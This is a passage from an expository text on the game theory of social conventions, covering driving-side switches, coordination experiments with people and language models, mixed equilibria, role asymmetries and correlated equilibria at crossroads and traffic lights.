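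Adaptive play thus favours the risk-dominant convention, even when another would make everyone better off. It also tends to favour compromise. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, imagines couples who must agree on who owns marital property. Joint ownership gives each partner 3, while sole ownership gives the owner 5 and the other partner 1. If the convention is that women are sole owners, men will start proposing joint ownership once a quarter of women do. If the convention is joint ownership, men will demand sole ownership only once three eighths of women are ready to concede it. The unequal convention is easier to replace because the partner without property has less to lose by trying something else.

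These predictions depend partly on how people err. Young reports that populations settle on the risk-dominant convention under a wide range of assumptions about mistakes. Ille finds in *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions* that the selected convention may change if people make fewer mistakes when mistakes would reduce their payoffs more, unless the payoffs have a certain symmetry. With odds of 1 in 100 million, the predicted outcome can also take a very long time to arrive.

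Switching a population from left to right takes as many mistakes as switching it from right to left, so the theory favours neither side. It predicts uniformity within a community and differences between communities that have little contact. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, adds that a norm should stay in place for long periods and then change quickly. Foot binding in China, for example, lasted for centuries and disappeared almost entirely within a generation.

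### How countries came to drive on the left or the right

Young uses European driving to illustrate how conventions grow from accumulated precedents. According to National Geographic's *The Right (and Left) Stuff*, keeping to one side was mostly a custom for centuries, and it mattered little because there were few travellers. Local habits may have come from how people rode and drove. A rider who kept left had the right hand free to greet or fight oncoming travellers. Drivers of large wagons often sat on the left rear horse, and History.com's *Why Do Some Countries Drive on the Left Side of the Road?* explains that keeping right let them sit near the centre of the road and judge the gap as another wagon passed.

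A popular story credits the French Revolution with the spread of driving on the right, but the Revolution cannot explain the Russian custom, which was at least eighty years older. WorldStandards, a private reference site, reports that a Danish envoy saw Russians passing on the right in 1709 and that Empress Elizabeth made this the law in 1752. The site also repeats the popular story, in which French aristocrats travelled on the left and forced peasants to the right, then joined the peasants after 1789 to avoid attention. It dates an official keep-right rule in Paris to 1794. Piatecki's *Pourquoi conduit-on à droite ?* treats the left as the original norm and the revolutionaries' wish to break with old customs as only one proposed reason for the change.

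Cars made it a bigger problem that places drove on different sides of the road. Henry Ford put the Model T's steering wheel on the left, which suited roads where people drove on the right. Canada, Italy and Spain moved to the right in the 1920s and most of Eastern Europe followed in the 1930s, according to National Geographic. Canada switched to ease traffic to and from the United States. Austria changed province by province, from west to east, and Vienna switched only in 1938.

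In an isolated country, driving on the left and driving on the right have equal payoffs, but where many drivers cross a border, the side that neighbouring countries use has a higher payoff. This advantage grows as more neighbours adopt the same side, so one country's switch makes the next more likely.

### Why a switch needs a date

By 1967 Sweden was driving on the left while Norway and Finland drove on the right. No Swedish driver could gain by moving to the right alone, and a gradual change would have been disastrous. If a share *p* of drivers keeps right, the average payoff in the driving-side game is (2*p* − 1)². The payoff is 1 when everyone keeps to the same side, 0.64 when a tenth of drivers have switched, and 0 at the halfway point, which any gradual change has to pass through.

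Gradual change is also unlikely to start. Young describes a version of the model in which people are less likely to make a mistake the more they would lose by it. The chance of a mistake is 1/(1 + *e*^(*βL*)), where *L* is the loss and *β* measures how sensitive people are to it. If *β* = 2 and the population keeps right, a driver who loses 2 by keeping left, as in the driving-side table, does so about 18 times in a thousand. If the payoff from meeting head-on were −10 instead of −1, the loss would be 11 and the driver would make the mistake about once in 3.6 billion times. Scattered mistakes could perhaps shift a custom among carts on quiet lanes, but they almost never happen in fast traffic.

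The Swedish government changed everyone's expectations at once by setting a time for the switch from left to right. In a 1955 referendum, 83 per cent of voters had rejected the change, but it went ahead on 3 September 1967. According to Vanderbilt Cup Races' *Greg O's Garage*, the authorities banned non-essential traffic from 1 to 6 a.m. Any vehicle still on the road at 4.50 had to stop, move carefully to the right-hand side and stop again, and it could drive on at 5.00. The podcast 99% Invisible reports that 7.8 million Swedes changed sides that day. Each could safely keep right because they knew that all the others had heard the same announcement.

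Samoa switched in the opposite direction, from right to left, on 7 September 2009. It has no land borders, and its government wanted people to be able to import cheaper used cars from Australia and New Zealand, where people drive on the left. The government declared a two-day public holiday, lowered speed limits and restricted alcohol sales during the change. Samoa needed a fixed date for the same reason as Sweden, although it gained something different from switching.

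### Experiments with people

In an experiment that Young describes, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) watched conventions form where none had existed. They showed the same face to groups of 24 to 96 people for 25 rounds. In each round they paired people anonymously and gave them 20 seconds to suggest a name for the face. Partners earned a reward if their names matched and paid a small penalty if they didn't. Participants could choose any name, saw only their own partners' suggestions, and knew nothing about the group as a whole.

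The result depended on who met whom. In one trial, each person met only their four nearest neighbours on a ring, and by round 10 five local conventions had formed, with disputed borders between them. In another, anyone could meet anyone. Mismatches were more common at first, but one name was dominant by round 10 and had displaced all the others by round 24. Local contact therefore helps people agree early but can leave a population divided.

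Gallo (2014), which Young also describes, tested whether people respond to samples of past play. Groups of six buyers bargained for 50 rounds with a computerized seller over how to divide 17 units, and both sides got nothing if their demands added up to more than 17. Each buyer saw a sample of the seller's recent demands on neighbouring buyers. In 11 of 13 trials, at least five of the six buyers settled on the same demand, after 33 rounds on average. Buyers demanded about 10 per cent more in a network where everyone had four neighbours than in a star-shaped network, where most had only one. Adaptive play predicts this difference, because a few high demands from the seller are enough to make a buyer who has seen only a small sample ask for less.

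*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) studied how a minority can overturn a convention. Ten online groups, with 194 participants in all, first agreed on a name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one. The new name took over when confederates made up about a quarter of the group, while smaller minorities generally failed.

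Since the two names were equally good, the simple calculation would put the tipping point at one half. A smaller share of confederates can succeed because they never switch and because the others see only small samples. Suppose everyone else uses whichever name is more common in a random sample of five recent choices. If confederates make up 25 per cent of a large population, about one sample in ten will contain three or more uses of the new name at the start. People who see such a sample start using the new name, which makes it more common in later samples, and eventually nearly everyone uses it. If confederates make up 15 per cent, use of the new name levels off at about a fifth of the population.

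### Experiments with language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the naming game with language models in place of people. They paired agents at random in populations of 24 to 200. Each agent picked a letter from a list, earned points for matching its partner, and remembered only its own recent rounds. The populations settled on shared letters without central direction. The populations also favoured some letters over others even when single agents with no history had shown no preference, so testing one agent would not have revealed which convention a population would adopt. Committed minorities could overturn a convention, but the size needed varied with the model and the convention.

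Those agents had earlier rounds to learn from. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether models could match at the first attempt, using only focal points. They gave more than 20 models the questions that an earlier study had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions, and each question asked the player to choose from a short list. The instructions were to pick an option, to guess a partner's choice, or to try to choose the same option as a partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The score is the chance that two randomly drawn players match, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement scores 5.

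The main comparison pooled seven open-weight models. They agreed more than people did when simply asked to pick, because people followed their own tastes. When the task was to guess or to coordinate, people improved and the models' lead shrank. The models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat them on the Nottingham ones.

The gaps between people and models were largest on three Nottingham questions. Asked to choose among five times of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. From a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever came first, which could not help them agree because the order changed between runs. Among five prizes, people chose money and scored 4.33 when trying to coordinate, while the models most often chose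 chocolate and scored 2.71.

The models picked options that stood out, but often not the ones that stood out to people. When told to choose the most distinctive option, they picked Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States, and "win nothing", the only option on the list of prizes that gave no prize. From a list of years, they frequently picked 1979 because it was the only prime number. Telling them to answer as a person from Nottingham raised their score on the Saturday-night question to 4.74, above the human score, but did not help with Florida.

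More reasoning did not clearly help either, and sometimes made results worse, when Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two open-weight OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. The larger model's logs often contained elaborate arguments that ended in an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option. When asked to answer as someone from Nottingham, the model often chose 1978 over the more obvious 2000, because Nottingham Forest had won the football league in 1978. Longer reasoning turns up more reasons why an option might stand out, and two players may well find different ones. Stronger models could behave differently, but they would face the same difficulty.

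Adding GPT-oss-120B's answers to people's answers lowered the coordination score by 0.54 for Amsterdam and 0.87 for Nottingham. Telling the model to answer as a local reduced these losses to 0.09 and 0.49. A population whose members coordinate well with each other can still coordinate poorly with newcomers who find different things prominent.

The models did better at a bargaining game in which the players' positions on a board gave them a way to decide who should get what. Two players independently assign each of several disks to one of them. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Playing against recorded human choices, GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a programmed strategy that gives each disk to the nearer player. Together, it and its human partner earned about 61 points, compared with about 51 for two humans.

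## Why identical players can match more easily than they can differ

Two copies of one computer program can share a two-way road if the program always keeps right. At a crossroads, the copies crash if the program always goes, and neither moves if it always yields. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes two robots that start midway between two charging bays and need to take different ones. If the robots are identical and follow the same fixed rule, both turn left or both turn right.

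Better reasoning does not help identical players choose differently. One robot might predict that the other will go left and so go right, but the other reasons the same way and also goes right. They need either something that distinguishes them or some randomness. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) states that identical agents who never randomize provably miss the best payoff in games that reward different choices. In the remedy it describes, each agent draws a random string of digits and announces it. The strings will probably differ, so the agents can use them to order themselves. Agents who cannot announce anything must rely on chance alone, which often fails to separate them.

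### The best chances of matching and differing

Suppose two players choose independently among *K* options, and each picks option *k* with the same probability *p*ₖ. They match with probability *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*_K². If one option has probability 1, the sum is 1 and they always match.

The players differ most often when this sum is smallest. That happens when every option has probability 1/*K*, because the squared gaps between the *p*ₖ and 1/*K* add up to this sum minus 1/*K*, which cannot be negative. The players therefore match at least 1/*K* of the time and differ at most 1 − 1/*K* of the time. With two options, they differ at most half the time.

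Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove the general result for *N* players. The best chance that all of them match is still 1. For all of them to differ, they must share out some set of *N* options, which they can do in *N*! ways, each as likely as the product of those options' probabilities. If two options have unequal probabilities, replacing both with their average raises the product of the two and leaves their sum unchanged, so the chance that everyone differs cannot fall. Equal probabilities are therefore best. The first player can then take anything, the second avoids the first with probability 1 − 1/*K*, the third avoids both with probability 1 − 2/*K*, and so on:

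best chance that all differ = (1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*)

| Players | Options | Best chance that all match | Best chance that all differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 100% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 22% |
| 5 | 8 | 100% | 21% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 4% |

The same formula gives the chance that everyone in a room has a different birthday, which is already below one half for 23 people.

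The limit depends only on the numbers of players and options. As Yuan and colleagues point out, it holds for every language model and prompt, as long as all the players draw independently from the same distribution. Two players are certain to differ only if their distributions share no options, and certain to match only if their distributions are identical.

Two players who choose with the same probabilities may still fail to match, just as two people who each toss a coin match only half the time. Players also need a shared way to pick out an option. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, study people with identical preferences who play a coordination game repeatedly without knowing how their partners will respond to its several equilibria. This uncertainty limits how well the players can coordinate at first. In some of the paper's examples, they use precedents as focal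 points once they have established them.

### The crossroads without roles

At the crossroads, drivers who go half the time differ as often as possible, but they also crash in a quarter of their encounters. If each driver goes with probability *q*, exactly one goes with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and the two then average 2.5. They crash with probability *q*², and otherwise both yield and get nothing. The average payoff per driver is therefore

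2.5 × 2*q*(1 − *q*) − 10*q*² = 5*q* − 15*q*²

| Each driver's chance of going | Exactly one goes | Both yield | Both crash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 1/6 | 27.8% | 69.4% | 2.8% | 0.42 |
| 1/5 (mixed equilibrium) | 32% | 64% | 4% | 0.40 |
| 1/3 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% | 0 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 25% | 25% | −1.25 |

If both drivers had to go with the same probability, the best choice would be one time in six, which would leave them slightly better off than the mixed equilibrium. But against someone who goes one time in six, the expected payoff is 0.83 for going and only 0.33 for yielding, so each driver would be tempted to go more often.

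Either way, their average payoff is far below the 2.5 it would be if one always went and the other always yielded. Making crashes worse does not help. If a crash were worth −1,000, drivers in the mixed equilibrium would go so rarely that their average payoff would be 0.006.

Players who know that they think alike still cannot reliably make different choices. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called players superrational if they assume that everyone else will reach the same conclusion as they do. Superrational drivers could all keep right if that side stood out to them. But in one of Hofstadter's puzzles, 20 people learn that one of them will receive a billion dollars if exactly one sends a telegram. The best common rule is for each to send one with probability 1/20, which succeeds only 38 per cent of the time.

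### Why the mixture lasts at the crossroads but not on the road

Suppose a large population plays the crossroads game, drivers cannot tell one another apart, and people tend to copy whoever does better. If a share *x* of drivers go, the payoff is 3 − 13*x* for going and 2*x* for yielding, a difference of 3 − 15*x*. When 10 per cent go, the payoff is 1.7 for going and 0.2 for yielding, so more drivers start to go. When 30 per cent go, the payoff is −0.9 for going and 0.6 for yielding, so some switch to yielding. In both cases the share returns to 20 per cent, where the two payoffs are equal.

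On the two-way road, by contrast, a side becomes more attractive as more people use it, so even a slight departure from an equal split grows until everyone uses the same side.

The replicator equation, a standard model of imitation and natural selection, describes both cases. Under this equation, *x* changes at a rate equal to *x*(1 − *x*) times the difference in payoffs. Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, show that a mixture is stable if and only if each action earns more against the other than the other earns against itself, which is the definition of an anti-coordination game. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* shows that the mixture in a coordination game is always unstable under the same equation.

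Biologists ask whether a small group of newcomers with a different strategy could spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines an established strategy as evolutionarily stable if newcomers do worse against it than it does against itself. It is also stable if newcomers do equally well against it but worse against one another than it does against them. In a mixed equilibrium, both actions have the same expected payoff, so newcomers always do as well against the established strategy as it does against itself. Its stability then depends on which strategy does better against the newcomers.

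At the crossroads, established drivers go one time in five. Newcomers who go half the time average −1.25 against one another, while established drivers average 0.1 against them. Newcomers who always yield average 0 against one another, while established drivers average 0.6 against them. If newcomers go with probability *q*, the established drivers' advantage is 15(0.2 − *q*)², which is positive unless *q* is 0.2. On the two-way road, drivers who choose a side by coin toss average 0 against anyone, but newcomers who keep right get 1 against one another, so they spread.

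The test does not distinguish between a population in which everyone goes one time in five and one in which a fifth of the drivers always go. A stable outcome is also not necessarily a good one. On the road, imitation moves drivers from a mixture with a payoff of 0 to a convention with a payoff of 1, but at the crossroads it moves them to a mixture with a payoff of 0.4. Once drivers can see a difference in role, they can make their choices depend on it, and the crossroads mixture is no longer stable.

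These results also assume that payoffs from the game are the only reason one type spreads faster than another. *Density games* derives the same conditions for a population whose size can change, provided both types have equal growth rates. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025) shows that unequal growth rates can turn almost any outcome into another. For instance, cooperators may survive in what looks like a prisoner's dilemma because they reproduce faster for reasons unrelated to the game. Similarly, if people admired drivers who went first and therefore copied them, more than a fifth would end up going.

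People need to differ only when they cannot share the task. Sasaki and Okada consider two neighbours who find their front porch covered in snow. If each can only shovel or stay inside, the population settles into a mixture of people who shovel and people who don't. If people can choose how much to shovel, and each additional amount is more tiring than the last, everyone settles on the same intermediate level of effort. Two drivers at a crossroads cannot compromise in this way, because each must either go or wait.

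### Language models playing their own copies

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies of a language model can do better than players who randomize independently. They gave 13 models a series of two-player games with between two and ten actions. Two copies of the same model saw the payoff table, were told that the other player was a copy, and each gave a probability for every action. The copies played once, without communicating. The researchers rotated the names of the actions so that a model could not seem to coordinate just by favouring the first one listed.

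The score compares the pair's total payoff, *a*, with the best possible total (*O*), the worst possible total (*W*) and the total from the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy (*N*). It is (*a* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*) if *a* is above *N*, and (*a* − *N*)/(*N* − *W*) if *a* is below it. The best possible outcome scores 1, the equilibrium benchmark 0 and the worst outcome −1. At the crossroads, *O* is 5, *W* is −20 and *N* is 0.8. Two drivers who each went one time in six would score less than 0.01.

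Eleven of the models were open-weight, so anyone can download them, and had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Their results depended more on the game than on their size. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt, and most open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. Anti-coordination was the hardest game, and Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5 in it. In a game with two actions that pays players equally for differing and nothing for matching, a score of −0.5 means that they differ only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if each player tossed a coin.

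The other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, are larger systems that Google and OpenAI host. Gemini reached the best possible outcome in five of the seven scored games. GPT-5.6 scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and the battle of the sexes. It scored at least 0.86 in the other four, including anti-coordination. In the simple two-action game, a score of 0.86 would mean that the players chose different actions 93 per cent of the time.

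Two copies that choose between two options by drawing independently from the same distribution will differ at most half the time. Better reasoning or a better choice of probabilities would not raise that limit. Different random seeds would not help either, because each copy would be equally likely to receive any given seed. For the copies to differ more often, something must lead them to use different distributions.

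The most likely explanation is that the copies knew which player they were. Sinishaw and colleagues describe querying the copies "as Players 1 and 2" in their method, but write in their discussion that the copies had no player index to break the tie. If the prompt included the number, or showed one copy as choosing the rows of the table and the other the columns, a capable model could adopt a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action and Player 2 the second". The hosted models may have found such a rule while the smaller ones missed it. If so, their success would show that they can use assigned roles, but it would not show that they can choose different actions without them.

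High scores in chicken are weaker evidence that players can differ. With the payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example, the best total comes when both drivers swerve, so two identical players could score 1 by both always swerving.

The open models also did worse in groups. Sinishaw and colleagues split four to six copies of a model into two teams, in games where only the number of team members choosing each action mattered. In the team version of the coordination game, the two best models scored 0.13 with two actions and slightly below zero with three. Any number of identical players can match, but only if they all settle on the same option.

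### Role labels, temperature and prediction

Yuan and colleagues tested what copies need in order to differ. In one version of their test, two agents had ten steps to clear eight coloured balls from a table, and they succeeded only if they cleared them all. At each step, both agents chose a ball simultaneously, without communicating. One agent could pick up a light ball alone, but if both reached for the same one, neither got it, so the agents had to differ. A heavy ball needed both agents at once, so they had to match. The main experiments used the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

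In the first tests, the agents had either identical descriptions or the labels "Leader" and "Follower". Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was zero. The agents never cleared a table of light balls in either version. They reached for the same ball, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again. The labels distinguished the agents but did not specify which balls each should take.

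Raising the temperature led the agents to choose different balls in some steps, but it also made them less reliable with heavy balls. Yuan and colleagues conclude that randomness cannot replace a distinction between the agents, which is too strong as a general claim. Two agents who chose evenly among the remaining balls would clear the table in the minimum of four steps only 27 per cent of the time, but within ten steps about 98 per cent of the time, because ten steps allow for six collisions. However, raising a language model's temperature does not make it choose evenly if one ball is still much more likely than the others. And at a crossroads, the agents may not get another try after a collision.

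Predicting the other agent worked better for light balls and worse for heavy ones. Each agent guessed which ball the other would choose and then responded to the guess. The guesses were right more than 90 per cent of the time when the agents needed to match, but agents who made no predictions already did well at matching. Only about 30 per cent of the guesses were right when the agents needed to differ, and seeing the other's past choices did not improve them. If an agent predicts which ball its copy will choose and avoids that ball, the copy has a reason to do the same, which makes the prediction wrong.

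The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agents finished in time. It combines the ball task with two others with the same rules, one about surveying areas and one about searching a home. The agents had the labels "Leader" and "Follower" throughout, and the temperature was 0.7.

| What the agents did | Needed to differ | Needed to match | Needed to do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the most useful action | 40.7 | 96.7 | 56.7 |
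| Chose whatever stood out | 47.3 | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Predicted the other agent | 72.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 |
| Divided the work by role | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 |

### Dividing the work by role

The method in the last row, which Yuan and colleagues call Theory of Scene, adds instructions to the prompt and needs no training. Each agent first works out whether the roles already assign the work. If they don't, it sorts the targets into those that need everyone at once, those that need exactly one agent, and those that have to wait for an earlier stage. It then orders the targets in a way the other agent can also work out, such as by order of appearance. Both agents take the first target that needs them both, and they divide the targets that need only one agent by role.

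In one episode, the table held four heavy balls and four light ones. Both agents began with red, the first heavy ball on the list. When only the light balls remained, the leader took orange, the first light ball on the list, for its own share. Both agents could work out the whole division from the table and the labels, so neither needed to guess what the other was thinking.

The method still fails if nothing distinguishes the agents. At temperature zero, agents with identical descriptions finished only 0.7 per cent of the tasks in which they had to differ. Calling them "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7 per cent, and calling them "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100 per cent. In all three versions, the agents finished every task in which they had to match. A single difference is enough, but labels with a natural order seem to make it easier to use.

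Much of the coordination comes from the instructions, which tell each agent to take a share according to its role and to expect the other to take the rest. The agents therefore begin with the outline of a convention and only have to fill in the details. When Yuan and colleagues added the same readings of role and task to the agents that predicted each other, success rose from 72.7 to 88.7 per cent where they had to differ but fell from 86.7 to 68.7 per cent where they had to match. The agents were still acting on separate predictions, which did not always agree.

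Agents that simply chose the most useful action tended to pick the first target on their own list. When one agent saw the list in reverse, their success rate rose from 40.7 to 94.7 per cent on tasks where they had to differ, but fell to zero on tasks where they had to match. Agents using Theory of Scene could often sort the targets by name instead, and finished 93.3 per cent of the matching tasks.

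Yuan and colleagues also had groups of agents harvest from a shared pool of 100 units. Whatever remained after each round doubled, up to 100. Five agents can keep the pool full by taking ten units each, so they can all follow the same rule. With 100 agents, the sustainable share is half a unit each, but harvests must be whole numbers, so half the agents have to take one unit and the other half nothing.

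## How roles and signals settle who yields

Two drivers who reach a crossroads together have the same choices and the same payoffs, but they come from different directions. If one is heading north and the other west, the northbound driver sees the other car on the right, and the westbound driver sees the other car on the left. This is a role asymmetry, a difference that both players can see and can base their choices on. The bare form of the crossroads game, which Sugden first published in 1986, has no such asymmetry.

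Take the rule "go if you are on the other driver's right, and otherwise yield". Suppose all other drivers follow it, and that a driver is equally likely to be in either position. The payoffs are then:

| Strategy | When on the other's right | When on the other's left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Always yield | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Always go | 3 | −10 | −3.5 |
| Follow the opposite rule | 0 | −10 | −5 |

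Nobody gains by breaking the rule, and 2.5 is the highest average that two drivers can both get. The opposite rule, "go if you are on the other driver's left", would work equally well if everyone followed it. Choosing between the two rules is therefore a coordination game:

| | Second driver favours the right | Second driver favours the left |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver favours the right** | 2.5, 2.5 | −5, −5 |
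| **First driver favours the left** | −5, −5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

This is the driving-side game with different numbers, and a population can settle it in the same way.

### Why stable play stops being random

Drivers who cannot tell one another apart end up in a mixture in which each goes one time in five, but a few drivers who follow a rule that uses position to decide who goes can upset it. Against ordinary drivers, a rule-follower averages 0.4 in either position, the same as ordinary drivers average against one another. Two rule-followers who meet average 2.5, while an ordinary driver who meets a rule-follower averages only 0.1. So rule-followers do better than everyone else however few they are, as long as they all follow the same rule.

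The biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker developed this idea in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976) to explain why animals often settle disputes without a serious fight. They argued that most real contests are asymmetric. One animal may be stronger, need the resource more, or have found it first. In most such contests, the stable strategy is to use the asymmetry to decide who gives way, even if it affects neither the payoffs nor who would win a fight. Serious fights can still occur when the contestants have poor information about the asymmetry.

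In 1980 the economist Reinhard Selten proved the stronger result that an evolutionarily stable strategy cannot involve randomness if two opponents never occupy the same role. At the crossroads, suppose that drivers in both positions go one time in five, and that some newcomers always go when they are on the right but otherwise behave like everybody else. As with any mixed equilibrium, the established strategy is stable only if it does better against newcomers than the newcomers' own strategy does. It does not, because when two newcomers meet, only one is on the right, and the other behaves as an established driver would, so the newcomers are not driven out. As their numbers grow, drivers on the left do better by yielding, which gives drivers on the right even more reason to go.

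The proof requires that opponents never share a role. Position at a crossroads meets this condition when two drivers are on crossing roads. Height or age meets it if people can always see who is taller or older. Group membership does not, because two members of the same group often meet, and their membership then doesn't distinguish them.

### Roles that change the payoffs

Being on the right doesn't change how bad a crash is for a driver, but other roles do affect the payoffs. Suppose a lorry meets a car, and a crash gives the lorry driver −4 and the car driver −10. "Lorries first" and "cars first" are both still equilibria, since each driver would rather yield than crash. But lorry drivers do better by going whenever fewer than a third of car drivers go, while car drivers do better by going only when fewer than a fifth of lorry drivers go. If a quarter of each group goes at first, more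 and more lorry drivers will go and more and more car drivers will yield. The unequal payoffs therefore make "lorries first" easier to reach, though "cars first" is still possible.

If one driver would lose more by yielding than by crashing, going is that driver's dominant strategy, and in the only remaining equilibrium the other driver yields. Giving way to a tram that cannot stop in time is prudent even without a convention.

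Blázquez de Paz, Bigoni and Le Coq argue in *Beyond Hawks and Doves* that a stronger side need not make agreement harder by sharpening the conflict of interest. In their model, two populations compete for a scarce resource, and making one of them stronger reduces what the weaker one loses when coordination fails.

### First come, first served

The most familiar arbitrary role is that of the person who got there first. Consider a hawk-dove contest in which two hawks get 0 each and two doves get 9 each, while a hawk who meets a dove gets 15 and leaves the dove 3. Suppose everyone follows what biologists call the bourgeois strategy, fighting for what they already hold and giving way over what they do not, and each person is the holder half the time. Someone who follows this rule averages 9, compared with 7.5 for always fighting, 6 for always giving way, and 4.5 for doing the reverse of the rule.

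The reverse rule, under which holders always give way to newcomers, is also an equilibrium with an average payoff of 9. Biologists consider it less plausible because holders would lose what they had whenever a newcomer arrived, and so would rarely keep anything long enough to use it. The simple game leaves this out because it counts each contest separately.

First-come rules also have the advantage of being familiar from other situations. Collins (2013), in *Spontaneous order*, quotes Sugden's account of a bridge on his way to work that was too narrow for two vehicles. When Sugden first reached it, he expected the driver who was closer when the two came into view of each other to have priority. He knew "first come, first served" from elsewhere, and other drivers had made the same connection. A convention that people follow in one setting becomes prominent in similar ones. Sugden concludes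 that the conventions that survive are those that become established fastest where no convention exists yet.

The analogy does not always pick out a single rule. The first driver could be the one closer to the bridge when the drivers see each other, or the one who reaches it sooner. A fast driver who is further away might be first only in the second sense.

Drivers can also misjudge their roles. Suppose each does so independently with probability *e*. If only the driver who should yield makes the mistake, they crash, and if only the driver who should go makes it, they both wait. If both make it, they swap roles and pass safely. The average payoff is 2.5 − 15*e*(1 − *e*), which is 1.8 when one judgement in twenty is wrong and 1.15 when one in ten is. When a driver believes they have priority, the probability that the other driver also goes is 2*e*(1 − *e*), and the first driver should go only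 if this is below one in five. The rule is therefore an equilibrium only if drivers misjudge their roles less than about 11 per cent of the time. When two cars pull up within a second of each other, it is easier to judge which is on the right than which arrived first.

### Traffic lights and correlated equilibrium

Drivers can also use a signal from outside the game to decide who yields. In 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium to describe such cases. In his model, a device picks a combination of actions at random, using odds that all the players know, and shows each player only their own action. The odds form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain on average by disobeying, given what their own signal reveals and assuming that everyone else obeys.

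At the crossroads, let *p*(GY) be the chance that the signals tell the first driver to go and the second to yield, and define *p*(YG), *p*(GG) and *p*(YY) in the same way. The first driver should obey a signal to go if

3*p*(GY) − 10*p*(GG) ≥ 2*p*(GG), or *p*(GG) ≤ *p*(GY)/4

and a signal to yield if

2*p*(YG) ≥ 3*p*(YY) − 10*p*(YG), or *p*(YY) ≤ 4*p*(YG).

The second driver's conditions are the same with GY and YG exchanged. The simplest traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver gets green half the time, so *p*(GG) and *p*(YY) are both zero. A driver with a green light knows the other has a red one and will wait, so going pays 3 and waiting pays 0. A driver with a red light knows the other will go, so waiting pays 2 and going pays −10. Each driver therefore does best by obeying the light, and averages 2.5.

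Real lights also turn red in both directions for a moment, because drivers cannot stop instantly. *Norms as Equilibria* (Lahno 2016) uses this phase to show that a correlated equilibrium can include outcomes that are not Nash equilibria. Both drivers waiting is not a Nash equilibrium, but a driver who sees only a red light cannot tell whether the other light is red or green. Suppose each direction has a green light 45 per cent of the time and both have red for the remaining 10 per cent. When one driver has a red light, the other then has a green one nine times out of eleven, so the average payoff from waiting is 1.6, compared with −7.6 from going.

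By the condition above, drivers should continue to obey as long as both lights are red at most four times as often as the other driver's light is green. In Lahno's version of the game, a crash has a payoff of 0 and yielding always has a payoff of 1, so drivers have less to fear from a crash. They should obey only if both lights are red no more often than the other driver's light is green.

A faulty traffic light can still be worth obeying. If it showed green to both drivers one time in nine and otherwise worked properly, a driver who saw green would do equally well, on average, by going or waiting.

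Rules about position fit the same definition. The drivers' directions of travel are the random device, and each driver's view of the other is the signal. Unlike these rules, a traffic light works even where the drivers cannot see each other or disagree about who was first.

### When private signals do better than taking sides

At the crossroads, no signal can give the drivers more than 2.5 each, because no outcome has a total payoff above 5. In chicken, signals can give the drivers a higher total payoff than any mixture of the pure equilibria. Suppose two drivers get 6 each if both swerve and 0 each if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. A third party draws one of three equally likely cards. One card calls for both drivers to swerve, and each of the other two calls for a different driver to go straight while the other swerves. The third party then tells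 each driver only their own part.

- A driver whose instruction is to go straight knows that the other will swerve. Obeying pays 7 and swerving would pay 6.
- A driver whose instruction is to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Obeying pays (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and going straight would pay (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

Both players should obey their signals, and each then averages (7 + 6 + 2)/3 = 5. Each would get 4.67 in the mixed equilibrium and 4.5 if a public coin toss decided who went straight.

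The signals have to be private. If the drivers knew that both had been instructed to swerve, each would rather go straight and get 7. A driver who sees only their own instruction to swerve has a reason to follow it, because the other may have been instructed to go straight. This makes it possible for both to swerve some of the time.

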